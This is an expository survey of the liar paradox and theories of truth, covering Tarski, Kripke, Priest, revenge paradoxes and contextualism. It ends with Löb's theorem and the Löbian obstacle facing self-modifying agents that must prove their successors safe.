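# The liar paradox, theories of truth, and self-reference in agent foundations

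## How does the liar paradox arise, and why did Tarski conclude that no language can define its own truth?

The liar paradox is a contradiction that follows from a sentence such as "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then it is not true, because that is what it states. If it is not true, then what it states is correct, so it is true. The argument uses only ordinary logic and the most obvious facts about the word "true", so something that nearly everyone takes for granted must be wrong. Philosophers have disagreed about what that is for some 2,300 years.

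In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski used the paradox to prove a theorem about what a formal language can express. Later logicians tried to get around the theorem by changing the rules of logic. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who were studying how an artificial agent might reason about its own beliefs, tried to get around it by replacing truth with probability.

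### Eubulides and Epimenides

Historians usually credit the paradox to Eubulides of Miletus, a Megarian philosopher of the fourth century BC, who asked whether a man who says that he is lying speaks truly or falsely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, Aristotle's successor Theophrastus wrote three papyrus rolls about it and the Stoic Chrysippus wrote six, all now lost. Athenaeus reported a gravestone on Kos with a verse attributing Philetas's death to the paradox.

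People often tell the story about someone else, Epimenides of Crete, who lived around 600 BC and supposedly declared that Cretans always lie. The New Testament letter to Titus quotes the remark as the words of one of the Cretans' own prophets and adds that it is true, apparently without its writer noticing a puzzle.

Epimenides' remark, read as "Every statement by a Cretan is false", is not a paradox. It cannot be true, since Epimenides is a Cretan and his own statement would then be false. But it can be false if some Cretan, not necessarily Epimenides, once said something true. Vann McGee, in lecture notes published as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference*, supplies the assumption that would make the remark a paradox, which is that every other statement by a Cretan is false. Eubulides' version needs no such assumption, because the speaker is talking only about what he is saying at that moment.

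"This sentence is false" yields a contradiction only if every sentence is either true or false, so one can avoid the contradiction by holding that it is neither. This does not work for "This sentence is not true." If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is exactly what it states, so it is true after all. Logicians therefore mostly work with the second version, which some call the strengthened liar.

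### The contradiction, line by line

In what follows, ‘A’ is a name of the sentence A, and True(‘A’) means that A is true. True is a truth predicate, which applies to names of sentences and should hold of exactly the true ones. The T-schema is the principle that, for each sentence A, True(‘A’) holds if and only if A. Tarski's standard example is that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) counted a definition of truth as adequate if every instance of the T-schema follows from it.

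The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) calls the schema's two directions capture (from A, infer True(‘A’)) and release (from True(‘A’), infer A). Let L be a liar sentence, so that L is equivalent to "not True(‘L’)". The assumption of self-reference is that such a sentence exists.

1. Either True(‘L’) or not True(‘L’). This is the law of excluded middle.
2. Suppose True(‘L’). By release, L. By self-reference, not True(‘L’).
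3. Suppose instead not True(‘L’). By self-reference, L. By capture, True(‘L’).
4. Both suppositions end with True(‘L’) and not True(‘L’) together, and line 1 allows no third case. So the contradiction holds outright.
5. By explosion, the rule that every sentence follows from a contradiction, everything is true.

Explosion follows from two ordinary inferences. Given both A and not A, we can derive any sentence, such as 1 + 1 = 3. From A, it follows that either A or 1 + 1 = 3 is true. Since not A rules out the first option, 1 + 1 = 3 must be true.

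Any theory of truth has to block one of these lines. Tarski blocked the T-schema for L by not letting a language contain a truth predicate for its own sentences. Theories with gaps reject line 1. Dialetheists, who hold that some contradictions are true, accept line 4 and reject explosion. Other theories keep classical logic and a single truth predicate, but restrict capture or release.

Anyone who rejects excluded middle to escape the liar must also weaken reductio, the rule that a supposition which leads to a contradiction is false. Line 2 shows that supposing True(‘L’) leads to a contradiction, so by reductio, not True(‘L’). The paradox then follows from line 3, without line 1.

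### Paradox without a sentence that mentions itself

Forbidding sentences from talking about themselves is a natural response to the liar paradox, but it would not be enough, because the paradox can arise without direct self-reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article gives an example with two siblings. Max says, "Agnes' claim is true," and Agnes says, "Max's claim is not true." Max's claim is true if and only if Agnes' claim is true, and Agnes' claim is true if and only if Max's is not. So Max's claim is true if and only if it is not true. Either claim would be unproblematic if the other sibling had said something ordinary.

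The loop can be any length. In *Truth and Proof*, Tarski imagined a book of a hundred pages with one sentence on each. Each of the first 99 sentences states that the sentence on the next page is true, and the last states that the sentence on page 1 is false. A loop can also arise by accident, as when someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that they are in room 101. No rule of grammar could catch that case, because the paradox depends on where the sentence is written.

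Stephen Yablo constructed a version of the paradox without the loop. In an endless queue, each person says that everyone further back is saying something untrue. If one of them speaks truly, then the next person speaks untruly, and so does everyone behind the next person. But that is just what the next person claims, so the next person also speaks truly, which is a contradiction. Hence nobody in the queue speaks truly. But then the first person's claim is true, which is again a contradiction. Philosophers still dispute whether Yablo's construction is circular in some hidden way.

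### Gödel numbers and the diagonal lemma

A ban on self-reference is less likely to work in a formal language, because the language needs only arithmetic, not a word like "this", to produce a liar sentence.

Gödel numbering, which Kurt Gödel introduced for his incompleteness theorem of 1931, makes this possible. It assigns a number to each symbol of the language, then codes each string of symbols as a single number. The code can, for instance, use the symbols' numbers as exponents of successive primes, so a string whose symbols have the numbers 3, 8 and 5 becomes 2³ × 3⁸ × 5⁵. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so one can always recover the string from its code. Facts about strings then correspond to facts about numbers. Replacing a variable with a numeral is a mechanical operation on strings, and a language with addition and multiplication can express the matching operation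 on their codes.

The diagonal lemma exploits this. Take any formula F(x), which expresses some property of numbers and thereby of the sentences they code. According to the lemma there is a sentence D such that arithmetic proves

D if and only if F(‘D’),

where ‘D’ is now the numeral for D's Gödel number. D is a fixed point of F: attributing the property F to D gives back something equivalent to D.

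The philosopher W. V. Quine had an English model of the trick. Take the phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation", and append it to its own quotation. The result is a full sentence about the outcome of a certain operation, and the outcome of that operation is the sentence itself. The formal proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* presents it, does the same with numbers:

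- Let G(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting the numeral for x into formula number x has property F".
- G(x) is itself a formula, so it has a Gödel number. Call it k.
- Put the numeral for k into G(x), and call the resulting sentence D.
- D now amounts to "the sentence that results from putting the numeral for k into formula number k has property F". But formula number k is G(x), and putting the numeral for k into it results in D. So D holds if and only if D has property F.

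The proof is short, but most people find it baffling. McGee complained that it has a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone. To make it less mysterious, György Serény's *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* derives the construction from an older puzzle. A predicate is heterological if it is not true of itself, and the puzzle is whether "heterological" is heterological.

Strictly speaking, D does not refer to itself. It contains a numeral for k, the code of a different expression, and only a calculation shows that the sentence it describes is D. This makes no difference to the mathematics, but it means that a ban on self-reference would not exclude D. D comes from substituting an ordinary numeral into an ordinary formula, so to exclude it one would have to restrict arithmetic severely. If a language contains arithmetic and a truth predicate, choosing "not True(x)" for F(x)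 gives the liar sentence L.

### Tarski's theorem

In *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, Salehi (2022) dates Tarski's undefinability theorem to 1933 and the diagonal lemma to 1934, crediting the lemma to Gödel and Rudolf Carnap. For arithmetic, the theorem is that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the Gödel numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic.

The proof adapts the liar argument into a proof by contradiction. Suppose that some formula True(x) picks out exactly the numbers that code true sentences of arithmetic. Then for every sentence A of arithmetic, True(‘A’) holds if and only if A. By the diagonal lemma, applied to "not True(x)", there is a sentence L that holds if and only if not True(‘L’). But substituting L for A gives that L holds if and only if True(‘L’). So True(‘L’) holds if and only if it does not, which is impossible, and therefore no such formula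 exists.

In a second form of the theorem, any theory that contains arithmetic and proves every instance of the T-schema for one of its own formulas is inconsistent. Adding a new symbol for truth to such a theory and taking the T-schema as an axiom therefore doesn't avoid the problem. The proof is the same as for the first form, and the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Tarski* includes a computer-checked version.

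If a theory's axioms and rules are mechanically recognisable, a formula of arithmetic can define which sentences the theory proves. No formula can define which sentences are true, so the provable sentences can't be exactly the true ones, and such a theory of arithmetic must miss some truths if it proves only truths. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (Salehi, 2020) shows that, for truth in the natural numbers, this result, Tarski's theorem and the corresponding version of the diagonal lemma are equivalent.

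He also sketches proofs of Tarski's theorem that don't use the diagonal lemma. One adapts a paradox due to the Oxford librarian G. G. Berry. If truth were definable in arithmetic, then so would be the property of being a number definable by a formula of fewer than n symbols. With a suitable convention about variables, there are only finitely many such formulas, so there is a least number that none of them defines. But "the least number that no formula of fewer than n symbols defines" can, with care, be written as a formula of fewer than n symbols, which would then define that number, a contradiction. Salehi leaves open whether this proof is free of circularity. Even so, it makes banning liar sentences look even less promising, since a definable truth predicate would produce a contradiction without them.

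### Object language and metalanguage

Tarski called a language semantically closed if it contains names for its own sentences, a word "true" that applies to them, and all instances of the T-schema. Such a language is inconsistent if the ordinary laws of logic hold in it, so avoiding the paradox requires giving up either semantically closed languages or ordinary logic. Tarski thought the drawbacks of changing logic were too obvious to need stressing, so he gave up semantically closed languages.

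The alternative is to speak about a language's truths from outside that language. The object language is the one whose sentences we call true, and the metalanguage is the richer language in which we do so. Tarski's toy case shows why the metalanguage must be richer. Suppose the object language has a thousand sentences and no word for truth. Then we can define truth by a list: a sentence is true if it is the first sentence and snow is white, or it is the second sentence and grass is green, and so on through all thousand. This definition contains every sentence of the object language as a proper part, so it cannot be one of them.

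A language with infinitely many sentences has too many truth conditions to list one by one, so Tarski defined truth in terms of the parts of sentences. "Fa" is true if and only if the object named by "a" belongs to the set of things that are F. "Everything is F" is true if and only if every object belongs to that set. Similar clauses cover "not", "and" and the other logical expressions, and together the clauses imply every instance of the T-schema for the object language.

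The metalanguage cannot define its own truth either, so truth in the metalanguage requires a further language above it. Consider "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4". At level 0 stands the arithmetical sentence

2 + 2 = 4.

Level 1 has a predicate True₁ for sentences of level 0. Its T-schema gives that True₁(‘2 + 2 = 4’) holds if and only if 2 + 2 = 4, and since two and two do make four,

True₁(‘2 + 2 = 4’).

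This is a sentence of level 1, and True₁ does not apply to it. To call it true one needs level 2 and a second predicate:

True₂(‘True₁(‘2 + 2 = 4’)’).

The two occurrences of "true" in the English sentence have become two different words. The same distinction blocks the liar paradox. By the diagonal lemma, level 1 still contains a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not true₁. But True₁ holds only of level 0 sentences, so this sentence is not true₁. The sentence is therefore correct, and we can state that at level 2 using True₂ without contradiction.

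The scheme keeps every law of classical logic. It also defines truth explicitly, without using terms about truth or meaning, and includes a proof that the definition meets Tarski's condition. Tarski argued that scientists lose nothing they need, since no science requires a semantically closed language. Quine thought people would get used to the subscripts, as they had to the idea that the earth goes round the sun, which even those who accepted it once called the Copernican paradox. He expected that "true" without a level might one day sound as nonsensical as the liar shows it to be.

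### What the levels leave out

Tarski's hierarchy replaces the single English word "true" with infinitely many truth predicates, one for each level. Nothing obviously prevents us from combining them into one predicate, "true at some level". If the hierarchy can express that predicate, the paradox returns. Let M be a sentence equivalent to "M is not true at any level". If M is true at some level, then it is not true at any level, a contradiction. So M is not true at any level. But M is equivalent to that conclusion, so the truth predicate one level above M must hold of it, which is again a contradiction.

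A defender of the hierarchy has to reply that no language in it can express "true at some level". This reply is consistent but awkward, because anyone who explains the theory seems to need the phrase. Even "Every language in the hierarchy has true sentences" can't be stated at any level. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that one has to stand outside the whole hierarchy to state that it exists. He could not see what language one would use to do this, because ordinary language is inconsistent by Tarski's own account and a regimented language cannot generalise about the levels above it.

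Saul Kripke raised a different problem in 1975. Suppose Jc says that everything Michael says is true, and Michael says that everything Jc says is true. In Tarski's hierarchy, each speaker's "true" must belong to a higher level than anything the other says, which is impossible. Yet the conversation need not be paradoxical. If Michael has also said that snow is green, then Jc's remark is false, and so is Michael's remark about Jc. The hierarchy therefore excludes much more than the liar. Even when levels can be assigned, the right one depends on what other people have said, which a speaker may not know.

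The usual reply is that Tarski was not offering a theory of conversation, because he held that the problem of defining truth has a precise meaning only for languages whose structure someone has exactly specified. He thought the best we can do for a spoken language is to replace it, or the part we care about, with a specified language that differs from it as little as possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* puts his view more strongly, describing the problem as meaningless for purely informal languages.

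This is a reasonable answer to Kripke's example given Tarski's aims, though it leaves everyday talk about truth without a theory. It doesn't solve the problem with "true at some level", because that phrase is about the hierarchy, which is itself a formal construction. Anyone who wants a single truth predicate for a whole formal language, including the sentences that contain the predicate, has to give up something Tarski kept, and the obvious candidate is classical logic.

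## Can a language contain its own truth predicate if we change the logic?

Tarski's proof assumes that a truth predicate either holds or fails of every sentence. If the predicate may do neither for some sentences, the proof no longer works, and a language can have a truth predicate for all its own sentences, including those that contain the predicate. Several philosophers had suggested this before 1975, mostly without constructing such a language. *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke 1975) constructed one. Graham Priest, the best-known dialetheist, prefers to let the predicate both hold and fail of the same sentence. Critics have constructed new liar sentences against both proposals.

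### Kripke's stages

Kripke starts with a classical language that can describe its own syntax, such as the language of arithmetic, and adds the predicate True. The predicate holds of the sentences in one set, its extension, and fails of the sentences in another, its anti-extension. The sets cannot overlap, but a sentence A may be in neither, and then True(‘A’) is undefined.

Compound sentences can now have undefined parts. To evaluate them, Kripke mainly uses rules due to the logician Stephen Kleene, known as the strong Kleene rules:

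- "Not A" is true if A is false, false if A is true, and undefined if A is undefined.
- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other is undefined. It is false if both parts are false, and otherwise undefined.
- "A and B" is false if at least one part is false, even if the other is undefined. It is true if both parts are true, and otherwise undefined.

"Everything is F" works like a very long "and", and "something is F" like a very long "or".

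At stage 0 both sets are empty, but sentences without the word "true" already have their ordinary values. Stage 1 puts the sentences that were true at stage 0 into the extension and those that were false into the anti-extension. Stage 2 does the same with the values from stage 1, and so on. Kripke compares this to teaching someone the word "true" with the rule that they may call a sentence true exactly when they may assert the sentence itself. They can apply the rule to "snow is white" immediately, and then to "'Snow is white' is true".

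Let L be the liar sentence, equivalent to "not True(‘L’)", and let K be the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", which is equivalent to True(‘K’).

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | All later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | true | true | true | true |
| True(‘2 + 2 = 4’) | undefined | true | true | true |
| True(‘True(‘2 + 2 = 4’)’) | undefined | undefined | true | true |
| K (truth-teller) | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
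| L (liar) | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

At stage 0, L is in neither set, so True(‘L’) is undefined. L is then undefined too, by the rule for "not", so neither set gains L at stage 1. The same reasoning applies at every later stage. The truth-teller also stays undefined, because it could get a value only if it already had one.

### Why the stages reach a fixed point

Enlarging the two sets can give values to undefined sentences, but it cannot change existing values, because the strong Kleene rules never make a compound sentence true or false on the grounds that one of its parts is undefined. If "A or B" is true because A is true, it stays true whatever value B gets. Since the sets also start out empty, they can only grow.

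This would not work if "not A" were true whenever A was false or undefined. L would then be true at stage 0, so it would enter the extension at stage 1 and become false. That would make it true again at stage 2, and so on forever.

Some sentences get no value at any finite stage. One example is the claim that all the sentences in the infinite series "2 + 2 = 4", "True(‘2 + 2 = 4’)", "True(‘True(‘2 + 2 = 4’)’)" and so on are true, because at every finite stage some sentences in the series are still undefined. Kripke therefore adds a stage after all the finite ones, at which each set contains everything it gained earlier, and continues from there. The process must stop eventually, because each stage that changes anything gives a value to at least one sentence that had none, and the language would otherwise run out of sentences.

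When the process stops, the two sets are a fixed point, meaning that applying the rules again leaves them unchanged. True holds of exactly the true sentences and fails of exactly the false ones, and A and True(‘A’) always have the same status, so the language contains its own truth predicate.

Kripke denied that he had changed logic. He regarded an undefined sentence as one that lacks a truth value, much as some arithmetical expressions name no number, and held that classical logic still governs every sentence that expresses a proposition. Most later writers treat the strong Kleene rules as a separate logic, called K3. Excluded middle fails in K3, since "L or not L" is undefined. K3 has no logical truths at all, because a sentence is undefined whenever all its parts are.

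The T-schema holds only in part. We can always infer True(‘A’) from A and A from True(‘A’). But "If True(‘L’), then L", read as "not True(‘L’) or L", is undefined, so the theory cannot assert the schema for every sentence. Hartry Field spent much of his 2008 book adding a stronger "if" to repair this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the liar, revised in July 2026, he has continued to develop the theory since.

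### Grounded, ungrounded and paradoxical sentences

Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value in the fixed point that the process reaches when it starts from empty sets. This is the smallest fixed point, and any sentence that is true or false in it has the same value in every other fixed point. The level of a grounded sentence is the first stage at which it has a truth value.

Unlike the levels in Tarski's hierarchy, these depend on the facts. Suppose Jc and Michael each say that everything the other says is true, and Michael also says that snow is green. Michael's claim about snow is false at stage 0. At stage 1 it is in the anti-extension of "true", which makes Jc's remark false. At stage 2 Jc's remark is in the anti-extension too, so Michael's remark about Jc is false. Neither speaker had to choose a level. We can still define Tarski's finite levels. True₁, for instance,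 means "true, and does not contain the word 'true'".

If Michael had not mentioned snow, the two remarks could have been ungrounded. Kripke thought that any adequate theory must allow for this risk, because no test of a sentence's wording can guarantee that the sentence is grounded.

The liar and the truth-teller, K, are both ungrounded, but they behave differently in other fixed points. If we start with K in the extension instead of with empty sets, K is true at stage 0, so it stays in the extension and we reach a fixed point where K is true. Starting with K in the anti-extension leads to a fixed point where K is false. We can therefore call the truth-teller true or false without contradiction, though there is no reason to prefer either value.

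L cannot be given a truth value this way. If L were true at a fixed point, it would be in the extension, so True(‘L’) would be true and L would be false. If L were false, it would be in the anti-extension, so True(‘L’) would be false and L would be true. Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence as one that has no truth value in any fixed point. This improves on Tarski's treatment because it explains why the truth-teller seems merely empty while the liar seems contradictory.

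### Dialetheism and the Logic of Paradox

Dialetheists think the liar argument has true premises and valid steps, so its conclusion, that the liar is both true and not true, must also be true. Priest and Richard Routley coined the word "dialetheism" in 1981, after a remark by Wittgenstein comparing Russell's contradiction to the two-faced Janus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998), they did so without agreeing on its spelling.

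Dialetheists need a logic without explosion, since they do not believe that everything is true. Priest's is the Logic of Paradox, or LP, which F. G. Asenjo had proposed in 1966 and which Priest named and made popular from 1979. In LP a sentence can be just true, just false, or both, and what is both counts as true. "Not" turns true into false and false into true, so if A is both, "not A" is both as well. The table for "or" is:

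| A or B | B true | B both | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | true | true |
| **A both** | true | both | both |
| **A false** | true | both | false |

LP uses the strong Kleene tables with "both" in place of "undefined", but it differs from K3 in its standard for a valid argument. In K3, a valid argument cannot lead from true premises to a conclusion that is false or undefined. In LP, it cannot lead from premises that are true or both to a conclusion that is false only.

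Let A be the liar and B be "1 + 1 = 3". A and "not A" are each true (and also false), but B is just false, so explosion is invalid. The usual proof of explosion first infers "A or B" from A, which is fine because "A or B" has the value both in the table. It then infers B from "A or B" and "not A", which is a mistake because both premises are true and B is just false.

We use the rejected step when we know that the keys are in the drawer or on the table, find that they are not in the drawer, and conclude that they are on the table. If we read "if A, then B" as "not A or B", LP also loses modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and "if A, then B" to B. Dialetheists reply that these rules are reliable for sentences that are not gluts, which on their view includes nearly everything people talk about. Anyone using the rules therefore relies on the assumption that the sentences involved are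 not gluts. That assumption is reasonable for keys and drawers, but it doesn't follow from logic alone.

Excluded middle stays valid in LP. Surprisingly, "not (A and not A)" is also valid, because the negation of a glut is also a glut. Priest accepts the consequence that all contradictions are false and some are also true.

A common worry is that a dialetheist could never be refuted, because they could respond to a proof of "not A" by accepting both A and "not A". Dialetheists answer that a contradiction needs evidence like any other claim, and that there is a strong argument that the liar is both true and false but none that Brisbane both is and is not in Australia. Priest counts consistency as one of several virtues of a theory, and argues that his theory's simplicity makes up for its inconsistency, since it needs neither a hierarchy of languages nor any restriction on the T-schema.

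### "Neither" and "both" amount to the same thing

The two approaches sound like opposites, one putting the liar in a gap and the other in a glut. But if A and True(‘A’) are interchangeable, as they are at Kripke's fixed points and in the corresponding theories based on LP, then "neither true nor false" and "both true and false" are equivalent for the liar:

1. "L is neither true nor false" means: not (True(‘L’) or True(‘not L’)).
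2. Replacing True(‘L’) with L, and True(‘not L’) with not L, gives: not (L or not L).
3. By the usual rules for "not" and "or", this is equivalent to: L and not L.
4. Putting the truth predicate back gives: True(‘L’) and True(‘not L’).

The last line states that L is both true and false, and every step is valid in both K3 and LP. A gap theorist who asserts that the liar is neither true nor false therefore asserts a contradiction. The gap theorist has to reject both descriptions instead, while a dialetheist can accept both. Rejecting a statement here does not mean accepting its negation.

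### What Kripke's theory cannot state

A revenge paradox is a new liar paradox built from the notion that a theory uses to deal with the old one. In Kripke's theory, the ordinary words "not true" are enough to produce one. The liar sentence L never enters the extension of True, so we want to say that L is not true. But "L is not true" is equivalent to L, so it is undefined too. Gaifman (1992) describes the puzzle this way: we seem unable to state that the sentence is not true without repeating it or saying something equivalent.

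Kripke acknowledged this, writing that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us", because one has to describe his construction in a metalanguage. In his view, people can state that the liar is not true only at a later stage of their language, after they have reflected on how "true" works. His theory describes how people use the word before that reflection, and he thought non-philosophers always use it that way.

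Kripke also considered closing off the truth predicate by making it false of every sentence outside its extension. Then "not True(‘L’)" is true and logic is classical again. But L is equivalent to that sentence, so L is true even though the predicate is false of it. A predicate that applies to exactly the true sentences of the new language must therefore again belong to a metalanguage.

Field adds an operator, "determinately", defined with his stronger "if", so that he can say the liar is not determinately true. But this allows a new liar sentence, "This sentence is not determinately true". Field responds that this one is not determinately determinately true, and so on through an infinite series of ever stronger operators. No operator covers the whole series, and *Generalized Revenge* (Murzi and Rossi, 2019) quotes his view that a unified notion of indeterminacy is "ultimately unintelligible".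 Field's theory has a single truth predicate, but it replaces Tarski's hierarchy of truth predicates with a hierarchy of determinacy operators, so it still cannot describe all defective sentences at once.

### "Just true" and Curry's sentence

Priest thinks revenge paradoxes show that dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, is right. He argues that every theory divides sentences into the true ones and the rest, and that a liar sentence belongs to the rest if it is true, and is true if it belongs to the rest. Adding gaps or further categories only gives the rest a new description, which can be used to build another liar. Dialetheists can accept each new contradiction.

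Dialetheists have difficulty saying that a sentence is true and not also false. In LP with interchangeable A and True(‘A’), even "L is true and not also false" comes out true, because it is equivalent to L. So calling a sentence "true and not also false" does not rule out that it is also false. Terence Parsons pointed out that the same problem arises in conversation. If you assert A and Priest replies "not A", he may still agree with you, since he might think that both are true.

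Priest answers that people can deny a statement without asserting its negation. Denying A expresses a refusal to believe it, and he would not both deny A and accept it. This works in conversation, but denial is something a speaker does, so it can't form part of a longer sentence such as "If his alibi is just false, he is guilty". A dialetheist can also rule out A by asserting "If A, then everything is true", but this is usually far too strong. Alice may not have had spaghetti for dinner, but if she had, it would not follow that everything is true. Berto's *Absolute Contradiction, Dialetheism, and Revenge* instead proposes a special notion of contradiction, and dialetheists reject contradictions of this kind as firmly as anyone else does.

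Priest's more basic reply is that the critic has asked for something nobody can supply. A dialetheist can call something "not true" in those very words, but cannot guarantee that the words will behave consistently. Priest thinks classical logicians cannot guarantee it either, because adopting explosion does not prevent contradictions from being true. It only makes every claim follow from them.

Curry's sentence is harder for dialetheists to accept because it leads to absurdity without using "not". Let C be equivalent to "If True(‘C’), then 1 = 0".

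1. Suppose True(‘C’). Then C, so if True(‘C’), then 1 = 0.
2. By modus ponens, under the same supposition, 1 = 0.
3. So if True(‘C’), then 1 = 0, without any supposition.
4. That is C, so True(‘C’).
5. By modus ponens again, 1 = 0.

In plain LP the argument fails because modus ponens is invalid. But a dialetheist who adds an "if" that obeys modus ponens cannot treat C as both true and false, as they treat the liar, because 1 = 0 follows if C is true at all. The standard response is to reject contraction, the rule that "if A, then B" follows from "if A, then if A, then B". The argument depends on contraction because it uses the supposition True(‘C’) twice, once to get C and once for modus ponens. Variants of Curry's sentence that concern valid arguments have led some logicians to restrict the repeated use of premises in general.

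This is especially awkward for Priest, who argues for dialetheism partly on the principle that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution. The liar and Curry's sentence look like the same kind of paradox, but he accepts the conclusion of the liar argument and rejects the Curry argument as invalid.

### A general recipe for revenge

Murzi and Rossi found a way to construct revenge paradoxes for all the main non-classical theories. They start from the fact that these theories all keep classical logic for ordinary sentences. In a gap theory, classical logic holds for A whenever "A or not A" does. Murzi and Rossi therefore give the word "paradoxical" two rules. If absurdity follows from "A or not A", we may infer that A is paradoxical. And if A is paradoxical and "A or not A" holds, absurdity follows.

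With these rules, a theory based on K3 collapses if it contains a sentence R equivalent to "R is not true or R is paradoxical". To see why, assume "R or not R".

- If R holds, then either R is not true, which contradicts R, or R is paradoxical, which gives absurdity by the second rule.
- If not R holds, then R is not true. So "R is not true or R is paradoxical" holds, which is R, a contradiction.

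Both cases lead to absurdity, so R is paradoxical by the first rule. But then R holds, so "R or not R" holds too, and the second rule gives absurdity without any assumption.

For theories based on LP, the recipe uses "unparadoxical", which applies to A if "A and not A" leads to absurdity. This turns the complaint about "just true" into a proof that an LP theory makes everything true if it contains such a predicate for its well-behaved sentences. Murzi and Rossi give similar arguments for theories that restrict the repeated use of premises or the chaining of arguments, and their 2021 paper extends the method to theories in which a sentence need not follow from itself. They think these results support the spirit of Solomon Feferman's 1984 complaint that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried out" in logics like K3.

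Critics have attacked the two rules the recipe depends on. Nava argues in *Dissolving the paradoxicality paradox* that we should not expect both rules to hold without restriction in K3 on any reading of "paradoxical". Lucas Rosenblatt holds that non-classical theories can express good notions of paradoxicality that obey different rules. A speaker at the University of Connecticut replied in 2021 that Rosenblatt's approach splits up paradoxicality much as Tarski split up truth. The critics have a point about R, since the proof that R is paradoxical already uses a rule for the word "paradoxical". But a theorist who gives up one of the rules still needs to explain which sentences are safe for classical reasoning, which was the purpose of the word.

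### Back to classical logic

Revenge also affects theories that keep classical logic and restrict the T-schema to well-behaved sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2026 revision discusses two recent ones, Feferman's from 2008 and Kentaro Fujimoto and Volker Halbach's from 2024. Both have a separate predicate for "determinate" and can prove that the liar is not determinate. But William Reinhardt and, more recently, Andrew Bacon showed that any such theory proves some sentence that it also classifies as not well-behaved.

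One example is a sentence S equivalent to "S is not both determinate and true". If S were determinate, the T-schema would apply to it, and S would be true if and only if it was not true. So S is not determinate, which means it is not both determinate and true, and S holds. The theory therefore proves both S and that S is not determinate. This is not a contradiction, but adding the natural principle that whatever the theory proves is determinate would produce one.

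Contextualists, including Charles Parsons, Tyler Burge and Michael Glanzberg, think that this kind of reasoning is correct and that a theory of the liar should explain it. We first conclude that the liar sentence is defective and expresses no proposition, so it does not express a true proposition. But if that is what the sentence states, it seems to be true after all. Contextualists hold that these two conclusions don't conflict because the context changes between them. In Burge's version, "true" has an unspoken subscript that the context supplies. The liar sentence is not true in the sense that applied when someone first uttered it, but it is true in the wider sense we use when we reflect on it.

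Contextualism keeps classical logic and accounts for the feeling that the liar's status shifts as we think about it. It also applies Tarski's levels to ordinary conversation without making speakers choose them. However, the evidence that "true" has a hidden subscript is weak, since the main reason to believe in one is that it would avoid the paradox. The sentence "This sentence is not true in any context" could also bring the paradox back. Contextualists can block it by denying that anyone can generalise over all contexts at once, much as defenders of Tarski's hierarchy deny that anyone can speak of truth at every level.

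## Can a reasoner assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities?

Theories with gaps or gluts change the logic in order to keep the truth predicate. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász instead kept classical logic and changed the predicate from truth to probability. Their language cannot express which of its own sentences are true, but it can express almost exactly how probable they are. Motivated by a theorem about proof, they developed the idea in November 2012 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

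### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Suppose an artificial agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule, or to rewrite itself into one. It cannot check in advance every proof the successor will find, so it needs a general principle that any action the successor proves safe is safe. If the successor uses the same formal theory as the agent, the agent has to prove within that theory that the theory is sound, meaning that everything the theory proves is true.

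The logician Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that no consistent theory of the usual kind can do this. Let T be a theory that contains enough arithmetic and has mechanically recognisable axioms, and let Prov(‘A’) be the arithmetical sentence stating that T proves A. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if Prov(‘A’), then A", then T proves A.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only when it can already prove A. If T proved this implication for every sentence A, it would prove 1 = 0. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, is the special case where A is "1 = 0".

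The proof is Curry's argument with "provable" in place of "true". It needs three facts about Prov:

- If T proves A, then T proves Prov(‘A’), because a proof is a finite object that T can check.
- T proves "if Prov(‘A’), then Prov(‘Prov(‘A’)’)", because it can also describe the checking.
- T proves that if "if A, then B" and A are both provable, then so is B.

Suppose T proves "if Prov(‘A’), then A". By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence C equivalent to "if Prov(‘C’), then A". T then proves each of these lines:

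1. If C is provable, then so is "if Prov(‘C’), then A".
2. If C is provable, then so is Prov(‘C’).
3. So if C is provable, then A is provable.
4. So if C is provable, then A. This is the only line that uses the supposition about A.
5. C, since line 4 is equivalent to C.
6. C is provable, since T has just proved it.
7. A, from lines 4 and 6.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the resulting difficulty for agents the Löbian obstacle. An agent can prove the soundness of theories weaker than its own, so it could safely build a successor that uses a weaker theory. But that successor would face the same restriction, and each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

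The obstacle can also affect a single agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that may act once it has proved some sentence A, or once it has proved that A is provable. Suppose it proves only that A is either true or provable. We would conclude that A is true in both cases, but the machine cannot always do so. Adding a truth predicate like Kripke's would not help, because Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged system.

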